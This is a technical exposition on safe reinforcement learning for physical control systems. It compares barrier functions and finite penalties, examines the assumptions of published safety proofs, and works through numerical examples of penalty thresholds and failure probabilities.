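An ordinary penalty, which is zero unless a constraint is violated, is also called an exterior penalty. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, describe such a safety cost for voltage control, $\max(|v-1|-0.05,\,0)$, where $v$ is the voltage as a fraction of its nominal value. It is zero when the voltage is 4.9% above nominal and 0.01 when the voltage is 6% above.

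Adding the quadratic penalty $c\max(0,\,x-1)^2$ to the worked example moves the solution to $x = 1 + 1/(1+c)$. With $c = 99$ this is 1.01, slightly over the limit, whereas the logarithmic barrier with $\mu = 0.01$ gives a solution of 0.995. Like a barrier with a small weight, the penalty is hard to minimise because the curvature near the limit is high. Just outside the limit, it is 200.

Exterior penalties are defined everywhere and do not distort behaviour that is already safe. But they give a learner no early warning. A learner that has only seen safe states has received no penalty, so its data contain no information about where the limit is.

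### Recentring and scheduling

A barrier can also pull the controller off its target, even far from any limit. Suppose a controller should hold $x$ at 0 and the limits are −1 and 2. The sum of the two logarithmic barriers, $-\ln(1+x)-\ln(2-x)$, is lowest at 0.5, halfway between the limits. With a task cost of $x^2$ and a barrier weight of 1, the total cost is lowest at about 0.16, so the controller would settle there instead of at 0.

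Recentring changes the barrier so that both its value and its slope are zero at the target. Feller and Ebenbauer describe two versions. Gradient recentring subtracts the barrier's value and slope at the target, which here gives

$$-\ln(1+x)-\ln(2-x)+\ln 2+\tfrac{x}{2}$$

Weight recentring gives the limits different weights so that the gradients of their barrier terms cancel at the target. With unit weights and a target at $x = 0$, the gradient has size 1 for the limit at −1 and size 1/2 for the limit at 2, so doubling the second weight balances them. Subtracting the barrier's value at the target then makes the cost zero there. This matters for undiscounted problems with no end time, where any nonzero cost at the target would add up to an infinite total.

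Gradient recentring keeps a convex (bowl-shaped) barrier nonnegative. The logarithmic barrier is convex when the limits are linear in the state. The barrier for an obstacle in the middle of a room is not convex, so subtracting a slope can make the cost negative in some places. The target can also lie temporarily outside the safe set, for example when a moving obstacle covers a vehicle's next waypoint. *Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2021) suggests recentring on a point well inside the safe set in that case.

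A scheduling function switches the barrier off away from the boundary. Cohen and Belta use $s(x)/h(x)$, where $s$ varies smoothly between 0 and 1 and is zero at the target. The task cost alone determines behaviour wherever $s$ is zero. This approach works for obstacles as well as simple limits.

The transition can make the barrier steeper. Suppose $s$ follows half a cosine wave, rising from 0 at a margin of 0.5 to 1 at a margin of 0.1. At a margin of 0.3, the scheduled barrier is half as large as the plain inverse barrier, but its slope is about −18.6 rather than −11.1 because $s$ is changing too. A narrower transition makes the slope steeper still, and in the limit the barrier becomes a step, which gradient methods handle badly.

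### Why a small weight makes the problem hard

Barrier methods were in decline by the 1970s, largely because of worries about ill-conditioning, according to the Simons Foundation's *Margaret Wright* (2014), a profile of one of Forsgren's coauthors. A tiny change to an ill-conditioned problem can greatly change its exact solution. Interest returned after 1984, when Karmarkar announced a fast method for linear problems that turned out to be closely related to the logarithmic barrier.

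Forsgren and colleagues stress that ill-conditioning comes from curvature that differs greatly between directions, not from high curvature alone. If we add a second variable $y$ to the worked example, with cost $y^2$ and no limit, the curvature along $y$ is always 2, while along $x$ it is 9.5, 46 or 406 depending on the weight. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, rises from about 5 to about 200 as the weight shrinks, and for small weights it grows in proportion to $1/\mu$.

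Gradient descent slows down as $\mu$ shrinks. It moves each variable by a step size times the slope, and a step size much above $1/406$ risks overshooting along $x$ when $\mu = 0.01$. If the step size is one over the largest curvature, shrinking an error in $y$ to 1% of its initial size takes about 20 steps at $\mu = 1$, 100 at $\mu = 0.1$ and 930 at $\mu = 0.01$. The variants of gradient descent used to train neural networks have the same basic difficulty, even though some of them rescale the steps.

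Newton's method, the usual choice in optimisation software, accounts for uneven curvature by fitting a quadratic to the cost and jumping to the quadratic's minimum. Forsgren and colleagues report that, despite earlier fears, ill-conditioning does little harm in a careful implementation of this method, because the rounding errors lie almost entirely in the steep directions, where they are not amplified. Ill-conditioning is a greater concern for learners, which use gradient steps and noisy estimates.

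Small weights also make the barrier more sensitive to measurement errors. An error of 0.005 in the measured position barely changes the barrier's push when $\mu = 1$, but when $\mu = 0.01$ it can make the measured margin zero or negative, where the logarithmic barrier is infinite or undefined.

### Lowering the weight in stages

An interior-point solver has to finish with a very small weight to solve the original problem accurately, but starting with one works badly. The barrier hardly affects the cost at $x = 0$, which is far from the limit, so with $\mu = 0.01$ Newton's first step from there lands at about 1.985, close to the task's own optimum and far outside the limit. Newton's method also converges quickly only within a region around the solution whose size is roughly proportional to $\mu$.

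The solver therefore starts with a large weight, finds or approximates the minimum, lowers the weight, and restarts from that point. As the weight shrinks, the successive minima approach the constrained solution, provided the problem is reasonably well behaved. Solvers often take only a few Newton steps per stage, since each intermediate answer serves only as a starting point for the next stage.

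With plain Newton steps, the barrier weight $\mu$ cannot be reduced too much at once. Starting from the minimum for $\mu = 0.1$ and cutting the weight to $0.01$ sends the first step to about $x = 1.25$, past the limit at $x = 1$, which was only 0.048 away. Halving the weight instead keeps the step just inside the limit, at $x = 0.996$. Forsgren and colleagues identify overshooting the limit as the real flaw of the classical method. Solvers can shorten any step that would leave the allowed region, and modern primal-dual methods reduce the problem by treating the barrier's push away from each limit as a separate unknown.

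A learner can follow the same schedule, but its intermediate solutions are policies, which are carried out on the real machine if it trains on one. Starting with a large weight then has a second benefit, because the early policies, which are the least reliable, are trained to keep the widest margins. Lowering the weight brings the system closer to the limit as the policy improves.

Changing the weight also changes the value function. A critic trained with $\mu = 1$ overestimates the barrier's contribution once $\mu$ is 0.1, and past experience stored with the old total costs produces wrong training targets. Storing the task cost and the margin separately lets the program recompute the total. The learner then needs time to refit the critic before the next reduction, or it will update the policy using outdated estimates. Feller and Ebenbauer note that their controller can lower the weight between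 time steps without losing stability, but it solves a new optimisation problem at every step and has no learned critic that could become outdated.

Discrete time steps can also make the barrier change abruptly. Suppose a cart approaches a limit at a speed of 1 and the learner records its state every 0.05 seconds. Successive margins might be 0.06, 0.01 and −0.04. The inverse barrier jumps from 17 to 100, then becomes meaningless once the margin is negative. Zhang and colleagues warn that such abrupt changes can make the actor and critic weights diverge during training. Limiting the slope with a relaxed barrier helps, as does shortening the time step.

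The learner should therefore stop lowering the weight much earlier than a solver would. The remaining margin has to cover the distance travelled in one step, the sensor error and the error in the learned policy. If these add up to 0.03 in the worked example, the weight should not go below about 0.06, even though a smaller weight would reduce the task cost a little.

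## Adding the barrier to the running cost, and what the optimal solution guarantees

With a margin, a shape and a weight chosen, the designer can write down the whole control problem. In the version that Cohen and Belta published in 2020, the system moves according to $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$ and the controller minimises

$$\int_0^\infty \left\{ x^\top Q x + R_u(u) + B(x) \right\} dt$$

The target is $x = 0$, where the system can stay without any input. The matrix $Q$ sets the penalty for being away from the target, and $R_u(u)$ is the penalty for control effort. The barrier $B(x)$, which here includes its weight $\mu$, is never negative, equals zero at the target and goes to infinity at the boundary of the safe set. The total is undiscounted and has no end time, so it is finite only if the system settles at the target quickly enough.

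### Deriving the optimal control

Take the control cost to be $u^\top R u$, where $R$ is a positive definite matrix, so that every nonzero input costs something. The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation is then

$$0 = \min_u \left\{ x^\top Q x + u^\top R u + B(x) + \nabla V(x)^\top \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \right\}$$

Only two of the terms in the braces contain $u$. Setting their derivative to zero gives $2Ru + g(x)^\top \nabla V(x) = 0$, and therefore

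$$u^*(x) = -\tfrac12 R^{-1} g(x)^\top \nabla V(x)$$

This is the formula that Cohen and Belta (2023), in *Safe exploration in model-based reinforcement learning using control barrier functions*, use for a system without input limits. It steers the state towards lower $V$, and it pushes harder where $V$ is steeper or control is cheaper. Substituting it back leaves an equation for $V$ alone:

$$x^\top Q x + B(x) + \nabla V^\top f(x) - \tfrac14 \nabla V^\top g(x) R^{-1} g(x)^\top \nabla V = 0$$

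Real actuators have limits. In the 2020 paper Cohen and Belta build the limit into the control cost. For a single input that must stay between $-\bar u$ and $\bar u$, the cost is

$$R_u(u) = 2\bar u r \int_0^u \tanh^{-1}(\zeta/\bar u)\, d\zeta$$

For small inputs this is close to $ru^2$, but its slope goes to infinity at the limit. The same minimisation gives

$$u^*(x) = -\bar u \tanh\left( \frac{g(x)^\top \nabla V(x)}{2 \bar u r} \right)$$

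Since the hyperbolic tangent lies strictly between −1 and 1, the input never exceeds its limit, however steep $V$ becomes.

### How the barrier reaches the action

The barrier appears in neither formula for $u^*$. It affects the action only by changing $V$, and the cart on its track is simple enough to show how. Its dynamics are $\dot x = u$, its task cost is $x^2 + u^2$ and its margin is $h = 1 - x^2$. The inverse barrier, recentred so that it vanishes at the target, is $\mu(1/h - 1)$. The equation for $V$ reduces to $V'(x)^2/4 = x^2 + B(x)$, and the optimal control is

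$$u^*(x) = -x\sqrt{1 + \frac{\mu}{1-x^2}}$$

Without the barrier, the optimal controller would be $-x$. With $\mu = 1$, the cart returns at a speed of 0.76 instead of 0.5 at $x = 0.5$, 2.3 instead of 0.9 at $x = 0.9$, and 7.1 instead of 0.99 at $x = 0.99$. Even near the centre it moves 41% faster, because the recentred barrier behaves like an extra $\mu x^2$ there. This controller is optimal for the augmented cost, not for the original one. Starting from $x = 0.5$, its task cost is about 7% higher than that of the plain controller $-x$, which would also have been safe.

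The link to the barrier's gradient becomes visible if we follow $\nabla V$ along an optimal path. For a system like the cart, with $f = 0$ and constant $g$,

$$\nabla V(x(t)) = \int_t^\infty \left\{ 2Qx(s) + \nabla B(x(s)) \right\} ds$$

The slope of $V$ at the current state is the slope of the running cost added up along the path ahead, so a steep part of the barrier changes the current action if the planned path later passes near it.

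The effect is larger in a system with momentum, such as the car driving towards a wall. The barrier $1/d$ depends only on distance, so its slope with respect to speed is zero. The brakes directly change only speed, so a controller that reacted only to the barrier's present slope would never brake. But $V$ depends on speed because, under the same braking plan, an extra 1 m/s now puts the car 3 m closer to the wall three seconds later. The barrier's slope at that later moment is therefore multiplied by three in $\partial V/\partial v$. The optimal braking is proportional to $\partial V/\partial v$, so a controller with the exact value function starts braking long before $1/d$ is large.

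### The safety proof, premise by premise

Cohen and Belta prove that the exact optimal controller brings the system to the target and never lets it leave the safe set. The proof rests on how $V$ changes along the optimal path. The minimum in the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation is zero, so under $u^*$

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -x^\top Q x - R_u(u^*) - B(x) \le 0$$

The remaining cost never rises, so if it is finite at the start and infinite at the boundary, the system cannot reach the boundary.

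The starting state must lie strictly inside the safe set, and $V$ must be finite there. The second condition is much stronger. The car that starts 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s meets only the first, because with the barrier $1/d$ its total cost is infinite whatever the driver does. Assuming a finite value function therefore excludes every starting state outside the viability kernel.

$V$ must also be smooth, nonnegative and an exact solution of the equation. Nonnegativity rules out $-V$, which also solves the equation in the cart example because the equation fixes only the square of $V'(x)$. The control computed from $-V$ is $+x\sqrt{1 + \mu/(1-x^2)}$, which drives the cart off the end of the track. Exactness matters because the proof requires $V$ to decrease along the path the controller produces. With a fitted critic, the action comes from a slightly different gradient, so the true $V$ may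 increase.

The last premise is that $V$ goes to infinity at the boundary, which Cohen and Belta infer directly from the fact that $B$ does. This inference fails in general, because $V$ adds up the barrier over time, and a system can pass through a region of very high cost quickly enough for the total to stay finite. For example, with $\mu = 1$ and no limit on speed, the total cost of returning the cart from the end of the track is $\sqrt2 + \sinh^{-1}(1)$, or about 2.30, although the barrier is infinite there. The cart is still safe, since its optimal control always points inwards, but the proof as written does not establish its safety.

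### What it costs to reach the boundary

How much a path to the boundary costs in total is a short calculation. A point at margin $h_0$ moves straight towards the boundary at any speed $v$ it likes, with running cost $v^2 + \mu/h$. Covering a sliver of width $dh$ takes a time of $dh/v$ and so costs

$$\left( v + \frac{\mu}{h v} \right) dh$$

Moving slowly prolongs the exposure to the barrier, and moving fast costs effort. The cheapest speed is $v = \sqrt{\mu/h}$, where the two terms are equal, and the sliver then costs $2\sqrt{\mu/h}\,dh$. The whole trip costs

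$$\int_0^{h_0} 2\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{h}}\, dh = 4\sqrt{\mu h_0}$$

For $\mu = 0.01$ and $h_0 = 1$ this is 0.4. The speed and the running cost both go to infinity as the point approaches the boundary, but the point reaches it after about 6.7 units of time and the total cost stays finite. A running cost that is infinite at the boundary can therefore still give a small total cost.

With an inverse-square barrier $\mu/h^2$, the cost of crossing a sliver of width $dh$ is $2\sqrt{\mu}\,dh/h$. The cost of going from $h_0$ to a margin $\varepsilon$ is therefore $2\sqrt{\mu}\ln(h_0/\varepsilon)$, which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. For barriers of the form $\mu/h^p$, the total cost of reaching $h = 0$ is finite when $p < 2$ and infinite when $p \ge 2$.

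A speed limit $\bar v$ prevents the state from crossing the region near the boundary arbitrarily fast. Each sliver $dh$ now takes at least $dh/\bar v$, so the inverse barrier alone contributes at least $(\mu/\bar v)\ln(h_0/\varepsilon)$, and its total becomes infinite too as $\varepsilon \to 0$. The logarithmic barrier rises so slowly that its total remains finite even with the speed limit. The table gives the smallest total for reaching the boundary from a margin of 1 with $\mu = 0.01$.

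| Barrier | Any speed allowed | Speed at most 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, $-\mu\ln h$ | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Inverse, $\mu/h$ | 0.40 | infinite |
| Inverse-square, $\mu/h^2$ | infinite | infinite |

If crossing the constraint boundary adds only a finite barrier cost, the optimal controller can choose to cross it. Suppose a robot that can choose any speed must reach the other side of a thin fence, and the margin is its distance from the fence. With the inverse barrier, driving from a distance of 1 on one side to a distance of 1 on the other costs 0.8 in effort and barrier combined. If going around the fence costs more than that, and is still more expensive after including the cost of being away from the target, the exact minimiser drives through the fence.

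Mathematicians studied this problem in celestial mechanics long before anyone used barriers in reinforcement learning. They minimise the action, which is the integral over time of half the speed squared plus $1/r^\alpha$, where $r$ is the distance from a fixed centre. Apart from constants, this is the same running cost with a single point as the obstacle. Fenucci (2026), in *A generalization of Gordon's Theorem to arbitrary winding number*, describes the same threshold at $\alpha = 2$. Paths that hit the centre have finite action below this value, which Gordon called the weak force case, and infinite action from 2 upwards. Gordon also considered loops that must wind round the centre a given number of times in a given period. With $\alpha = 1$ and two or more turns, the limiting paths with the lowest action all fall into the centre and come out again. Fenucci shows that for two turns this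 remains true up to $\alpha = 1.5$, and that above 1.5 the loops with the lowest action avoid the centre.

Even when colliding paths have a finite total cost, the optimal path may avoid collision. Poincaré noticed that colliding paths can have finite action and worried that the minimisers might be among them. *Geodesic rays of the N-body problem* (2020) credits a theorem of Marchal's with removing that worry for the standard N-body problem. Without such a theorem, the usual remedy is to change the exponent. *Classification of symmetry groups for planar n-body choreographies* (2013) follows a tradition going back to Poincaré in assuming a "strong force" that behaves like $1/r^a$ with $a \ge 2$, so that every loop with a collision has infinite action. A designer whose model has no input limits can do the same by choosing an inverse-square barrier.

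### Bounded controls close the gap for the inverse barrier

Cohen and Belta limit every input and suggest the scheduled inverse barrier $s(x)/h(x)$, so their method falls in the favourable cell of the table. In their simulated example, a point moves in the plane with each velocity component limited to 0.5. The margin is a distance, so it cannot change faster than about 0.71 per unit of time.

The missing step of the proof can be supplied for more general systems. Near any part of the boundary, $f$, $g$, the inputs and the gradient of $h$ are all bounded, so the margin changes at some maximum rate $L$. A system that starts at margin $\varepsilon$ has a margin of at most $\varepsilon + Lt$ after a time $t$. If the scheduling function is 1 throughout this region, then with weight $\mu$ the barrier costs at least

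$$\int_0^T \frac{\mu}{\varepsilon + Lt}\, dt = \frac{\mu}{L}\ln\left(1 + \frac{LT}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

over the first $T$ units of time, even if the system heads away from the boundary as fast as it can. This goes to infinity as $\varepsilon$ falls to zero, and so does $V$. Their conclusion therefore holds for the barrier they recommend, given the other premises. Their proposition, however, admits any function that is infinite at the boundary, nonnegative inside and zero at the target. A scheduled logarithmic barrier can meet all three conditions, and for that barrier $V$ can stay finite.

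The total cost of reaching the boundary is infinite, but it grows only logarithmically as the margin shrinks. With the inverse barrier, $\mu = 0.01$ and a speed limit of 0.5, the total cost of going from a margin of 1 to a margin of 0.001 is 0.41, and going to one millionth raises it to 0.55. The total does not reach 1 until the margin is about $2 \times 10^{-16}$, which is roughly where standard double-precision arithmetic can no longer distinguish a position near 1 from 1 itself. The theorem is correct about the exact minimiser, but almost nothing keeps a controller away from the boundary if its estimate of total cost is off by a few tenths. A larger weight raises all these figures, but the growth remains logarithmic.

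With a discount rate $\rho$, the rate of change of $V$ along the optimal path is $\rho V$ minus the running cost, so $V$ can rise and the proof no longer works. The conclusion still holds, because the discount factor up to any finite time $T$ is at least $e^{-\rho T}$, which is positive, so a path that reaches the boundary at time $T$ still has infinite total cost. A finite penalty, however, does shrink with discounting. At $\rho = 0.5$, a crossing that begins ten units of time from now counts for less than 1% of its full cost.

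All of this applies to systems without noise. *Singular Backward SDEs for Optimal Control with State Constraints* (2026) notes that when noise acts in every direction, bounded feedback cannot in general keep the state inside a given region.

### Why the logarithmic barrier can still work

Interior-point solvers use the logarithmic barrier for control problems with bounded inputs. Their solutions stay inside the constraints, even though a trajectory that touches the boundary can have a finite total cost. Malisani (2023), in *Interior Point Methods in Optimal Control*, proves that when the duration is fixed, every locally optimal trajectory of the penalised problem keeps a strictly positive margin from the constraint boundary throughout.

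The proof compares a trajectory that touches the boundary with a nearby one that does not. A simple case shows why the second has a lower total cost. Suppose a path runs up to the boundary at a speed of 1, touches it and returns. Shifting the path inwards by a small distance $\varepsilon$ reduces the barrier cost by about $2\mu\varepsilon(1 + \ln(1/\varepsilon))$ over the unit of time before the touch and the unit after it. Per unit of distance shifted, the reduction is about $16\mu$ for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $30\mu$ for $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, and it grows without bound as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The task cost rises by only a bounded amount per unit of distance, so a small enough shift lowers the total cost, however small the weight $\mu$ is.

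Two of Malisani's assumptions limit where the result applies. The first is that the optimal trajectories of the original constrained problem have neighbours that satisfy all the constraints strictly. The result therefore does not cover the robot in the fence example, because a path through the fence has no neighbour that reaches the far side without touching the fence. The second is that the barrier equals $+\infty$ everywhere outside the safe set, not just on the boundary. This definition already rules out crossing the boundary, as a hard constraint would, so the proof only has to exclude touching it. Most learning programs do not meet this assumption because they must assign a finite cost to states outside the safe set.

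### When the value function is not smooth

The proof's other weak point is its assumption that the value function is smooth. In *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systems with Parametric Uncertainties*, Mahmud, Nivison and colleagues (2020) object that Cohen and Belta have to assume this even though the cost is not smooth. Cohen and Belta accept the criticism in their 2023 paper, calling smoothness a "strong assumption" that may fail for various systems and safe sets.

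It fails in ordinary cases. An obstacle is enough, because the gradient of $V$ jumps wherever the routes to the left and right of the obstacle have equal cost, and the optimal action jumps with it. For a robot in the plane and a round obstacle, this happens on the line behind the obstacle, as seen from the target. The barrier's singularity need not be the cause, since $1/h$ is as smooth as $h$ inside the safe set.

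*Stability and stabilization* illustrates the same point with a dog that must pass an obstacle to reach a cat, and whose choice of side must be discontinuous at some position. This follows from a theorem of Milnor's. If a smooth controller brings a system to rest at a target, the set of all starting states from which it succeeds must be smoothly deformable into the whole plane, or the whole space in higher dimensions. A plane with a hole in it cannot be deformed this way, so no smooth controller can bring the dog to rest at the cat from every position outside the obstacle.

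This applies to Cohen and Belta's 2020 simulation, where the safe set is the plane outside a disc. If $V$ were smooth on that whole set, their proof would yield a smooth controller that reaches the target from everywhere outside the disc, but no such controller exists, by Milnor's theorem. Their proposition therefore cannot cover the whole safe set in this example. The 2023 paper notes that, with a similar obstacle, there are starting points from which no continuous, time-invariant controller can both avoid the obstacle and reach the target.

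The crease weakens the safety claim less than one might expect. If inputs are bounded and the barrier is the inverse one, every path to the boundary has infinite total cost, so a path with finite total cost never touches the boundary. This argument doesn't require a gradient, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, or optimality. Even a suboptimal controller is safe from a given start if its total cost from there is actually finite. The same holds for either route from a point on the crease.

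The formula for the action requires a gradient at every state, so it fails at the crease. The equation can still characterise $V$ through viscosity solutions. *HJB equations for certain singularly controlled diffusions* (2007) uses a version for problems in which the state must stay inside a region, with a boundary condition that Soner introduced. *Uniqueness Results for Second Order Bellman-Isaacs Equations under Quadratic Growth Assumptions* (2010) includes a quadratic-cost example in which the value function, when it is finite, is the only viscosity solution. Such results identify the right $V$, but fitting it with smooth functions will still round off the crease, and the fitted controller will be least accurate where it has to choose a side.

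Mahmud and colleagues also object that the penalty is superfluous. Approximating $V$ with a fitted formula requires a closed and bounded region, strictly inside the safe set, that the system never leaves. If the designer has already shown that such a region exists, the system is safe and the barrier adds nothing.

This objection is not convincing for the exact solution. When $V$ goes to infinity at the boundary of a bounded safe set, the states where $V$ is no higher than at the start form such a region because of the barrier. Without the barrier, $V$ would stay finite at the boundary, and the corresponding region could extend beyond the safe set. The objection is stronger for a learned controller, because the fit is accurate only inside the region and the system stays inside the region only if the fit is accurate. To avoid this circular dependence, the designer needs a bound on the learning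 error that holds from the first moment of operation.

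## Setting a finite penalty: when a soft constraint gives the same result as a hard one

Most learning programs assign a finite penalty to failure, so an optimal controller will fail whenever failing gives a higher return, even after the penalty. If the penalty is large enough, failing may never give a higher return, and the controller then behaves exactly as it would under a hard constraint.

A finite penalty can give the same result as a hard constraint in the one-variable problem used earlier to compare barriers. There we minimise $(x-2)^2$ with $x$ at most 1. Suppose we replace the constraint with $p\max(0,\,x-1)$, a penalty proportional to the violation. Just past the limit, $(x-2)^2$ falls at a rate of 2 and the penalty rises at a rate of $p$, so any $p$ of at least 2 puts the minimum exactly at $x = 1$. The logarithmic barrier and the quadratic penalty approach this answer as we adjust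 their weights, but never reach it. A penalty is called "exact" if some finite weight gives the right answer.

### A penalty that makes failure suboptimal

Massiani and colleagues prove a similar result for whole sequences of decisions. In their setting, the dynamics are deterministic, the rewards are bounded, and the run ends at the first failure, which incurs a penalty $p$. The discount factor $\gamma$ applies to both the rewards and the penalty. They call a value function safe if every policy that is optimal for it avoids failure from every state in the viability kernel (the states where failure is still avoidable) and achieves the highest return possible without failure. They show that every penalty above some finite threshold $p^*$ gives a safe value function, provided there is an upper bound $T_f$ on how many steps the system can survive after leaving the kernel.

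The proof compares a policy that eventually fails with one that copies it until just before it leaves the kernel. Up to that point the two earn the same. The failing policy then takes an action that leaves the kernel, for a reward of at most $r_U$, and fails within $T_f$ further steps. If $R \ge 0$ is the highest reward available outside the kernel, its value from the first state outside is at most

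$$R\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} - p\,\gamma^{T_f}$$

The other policy takes an action that stays in the kernel, for a reward of at least $r_V$, and then follows the best safe policy, which is worth at least some number $m$ from every state in the kernel. Raising $p$ lowers the first policy's total and leaves the second's unchanged. The second is strictly better once $p$ exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[ R\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{r_U - r_V}{\gamma} - m \right]$$

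When the penalty $p$ exceeds the threshold $p^*$, every optimal policy is safe from every state in the kernel. Safe policies never incur the penalty, so the best of them is also optimal for the hard-constrained problem. Increasing $p$ further does no harm in theory, because it doesn't change the optimal values inside the kernel.

### How delay and discounting set the size

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the agent has two routes. The safe one pays 0.5 a step for ever and is worth $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$. The risky one pays 1 a step for $T$ steps and then fails, so its value is $10(1-0.9^T) - 0.9^T p$. The agent prefers the safe route if

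$$p > \frac{5}{0.9^T} - 10$$

The penalty must exceed 4.34 if failure comes after 10 steps, and 108 if it comes after 30. The difference is mainly due to discounting, which reduces the penalty to 35% of its nominal size after 10 steps and to 4% after 30. The rewards before failure account for little of it, since they total 6.5 and 9.6 respectively. Massiani and colleagues' general formula gives 5.34 for the 10-step case, one more than necessary, because it allows for an extra unit of reward in the step where the agent fails.

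The table shows the thresholds for two discount factors. "None" means that the safe route is better even without a penalty.

| Steps before failure | Penalty needed, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Penalty needed, $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | none |
| 10 | 4.34 | none |
| 30 | 108 | none |
| 60 | 2,772 | none |
| 100 | about 188,000 | 36.6 |

A discount factor closer to 1 helps here for two reasons: the delayed penalty keeps more of its size, and the safe route's endless income counts for more. It can also make matters worse. In an example of Massiani and colleagues, a robot on a shelf loses 1 unit of reward per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and gains 1 per unit of time while it falls off the near edge. If it needs 5 units of time to cross the shelf and 1 to fall, the threshold is

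$$p^* = \tau\left(2 - e^{-5/\tau}\right)e^{1/\tau} - \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the agent's planning horizon, related to the discount factor by $\gamma = e^{-1/\tau}$. The threshold is 59 for $\tau = 0.2$ and falls to about 4.2 near $\tau = 1.5$. It then climbs towards 6, because a far-sighted agent counts more of the unpleasant crossing.

The penalty threshold depends on the task reward as much as on the discount. Massiani and colleagues simulate a satellite with a weak thruster that fails if it comes too close to the planet or drifts out of radio range. If the satellite is rewarded only for resting at the target orbit, any positive penalty is enough. If it also earns the reward for being at roughly the right distance at any speed, the threshold rises to 111, because it can collect the reward on its way to a crash. Subtracting reward for high speed and thrust instead gives a threshold of 136,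 because some states in the kernel then have a lower value than some states from which failure is unavoidable. A designer should therefore check whether the agent can collect task rewards on the way to failure before raising the penalty.

Applying the penalty sooner also reduces how large it needs to be. If the program could detect the first state from which a violation is unavoidable, one step along the risky route, and apply the penalty there, the thresholds in the two-route example would drop from 4.34 to 1.7 and from 108 to 5.1. This is another reason to include the stopping distance in a margin.

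### When the time to failure has no bound

The bound $T_f$ always exists in a deterministic problem with finitely many states, but smooth models of physical systems often lack one. In the earlier system $\dot x = x + u$, with $u$ between −1 and 1 and failure above $x = 2$, the kernel is $x \le 1$. From $x = 1 + \varepsilon$, full effort delays failure for $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ units of time, which is 6.9 units for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 13.8 for a millionth. With $\tau = 1$, discounting over that delay multiplies the penalty by $\varepsilon$. Because $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, the formula gives no finite threshold. A finite penalty may still work in such a system, but this theorem does not prove that it does.

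Massiani and colleagues accept the conflict but reply that smooth models are inaccurate at the edge of the kernel. A standard model of walking predicts that a robot can take arbitrarily many steps before an unavoidable fall, but they cite numerical studies in which a walker that can avoid falling can always stop within two steps. This reply is reasonable for a walking robot, but it makes $T_f$ an engineering estimate, and the threshold depends exponentially on that estimate. In the two-route example, estimating 30 steps when the true value is 40 gives a penalty of 108, but 328 is needed.

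### Why a huge penalty can still hurt a learner

When the threshold is unknown, setting $p$ to a million can make a fitted critic inaccurate, even though larger penalties are harmless in theory. The theorem assumes exact values, but in a fitted critic the values inside and outside the kernel are not independent. Adjusting a network to fit a large negative value at one state also changes its output at nearby safe states. Suppose the resulting error at those states is 1% of the penalty. With $p = 110$ the error is 1.1, which is tolerable compared with the safe route's value of 5. With $p = 10{,}000$ it is 100, and the critic's values no longer separate good safe states from bad ones.

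Massiani and colleagues warn that large penalties can cause poor exploration and ill-conditioning, so they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. They leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network represents the policy. Raising the penalty $p$ in stages until failures stop is a sensible compromise, but failures can also stop because the policy has become too conservative to approach the boundary.

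With some popular algorithms, a finite penalty is not exactly equivalent to a hard constraint even without fitting errors. Soft actor-critic, for example, adds a bonus to the reward for the policy's entropy, or randomness, scaled by a parameter called the temperature. Its optimal policy gives every action some probability, including unsafe ones, so no finite penalty reproduces a hard constraint. If an unsafe action is worth 1 less than the only alternative, the policy takes it 27% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 0.7% of the time at 0.2.

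*Viability of Future Actions* proves that a large enough penalty makes the probabilities of unsafe actions arbitrarily small. When the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the policy's most probable action in each state is safe, so a designer can train with the random policy and deploy only its most probable actions. The penalty has to grow with the temperature, because at a high enough temperature the bonus for randomness outweighs any fixed penalty.

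The randomness also helps keep the policy away from boundaries, much as a barrier does, because states near a boundary have fewer safe actions and so offer less of the bonus. In simulations of a pendulum and a hopping robot, policies trained at higher temperatures withstood more noise in their actions. The hopping robot also moved more slowly, and some training runs produced a robot that stood still.

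### A finite penalty puts a price on risk

For the same gain in reward, a less likely failure needs a larger penalty to deter it. Suppose a shortcut gains 1 unit of reward but crashes with probability 0.5%, and that the agent loses no other reward by crashing. With a penalty of 110, the expected penalty is 0.55, so the agent takes the shortcut. The penalty must exceed 200 to deter the agent, or 10,000 if the crash probability is 0.01%. In general, the agent accepts a failure probability $q$ whenever the gain exceeds $qp$, where $p$ is the penalty.

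In a finite problem where some policy is certain to avoid failure, a large enough penalty still gives the same result as a hard constraint, but the penalty required grows roughly in inverse proportion to the smallest failure probability that the agent must refuse. If every policy has some chance of failing, no penalty can guarantee safety, and a penalty alone is a poor way to limit the probability of failure.

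A simplified version of an example from Massiani and colleagues shows why. An agent chooses once between doing nothing and taking an action that earns 1 but always causes a failure. The designer allows failure in 10% of runs, so the best permitted policy takes the action with probability 0.1. With a penalty $p$ for failure, taking the action with probability $\theta$ has an expected return of $\theta(1-p)$. The agent therefore always acts if $p < 1$ and never acts if $p > 1$. If $p = 1$, every value of $\theta$ is optimal, including $\theta = 1$, which always fails, so no penalty makes $\theta = 0.1$ the only optimum.

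### Computing the probability of failure

Wisniewski and Bujorianu compute the failure probability directly and keep it separate from the cost. They divide the states into a forbidden set, a target set and the rest. For a fixed policy, let $S(i)$ be the probability of reaching the forbidden set before the target from state $i$. The system either fails on the next step or moves to another ordinary state and faces that state's failure probability, so

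$$S = QS + K$$

where $Q$ holds the transition probabilities between ordinary states and $K$ the probability of entering the forbidden set in one step. The expected total cost satisfies an equation of the same form, $V = QV + R$, with the expected running cost $R$ in place of $K$. The iteration used for the Bellman equation can therefore solve both. It converges if the policy is certain to leave the ordinary states eventually, which also rules out a policy that stays safe by never finishing the task.

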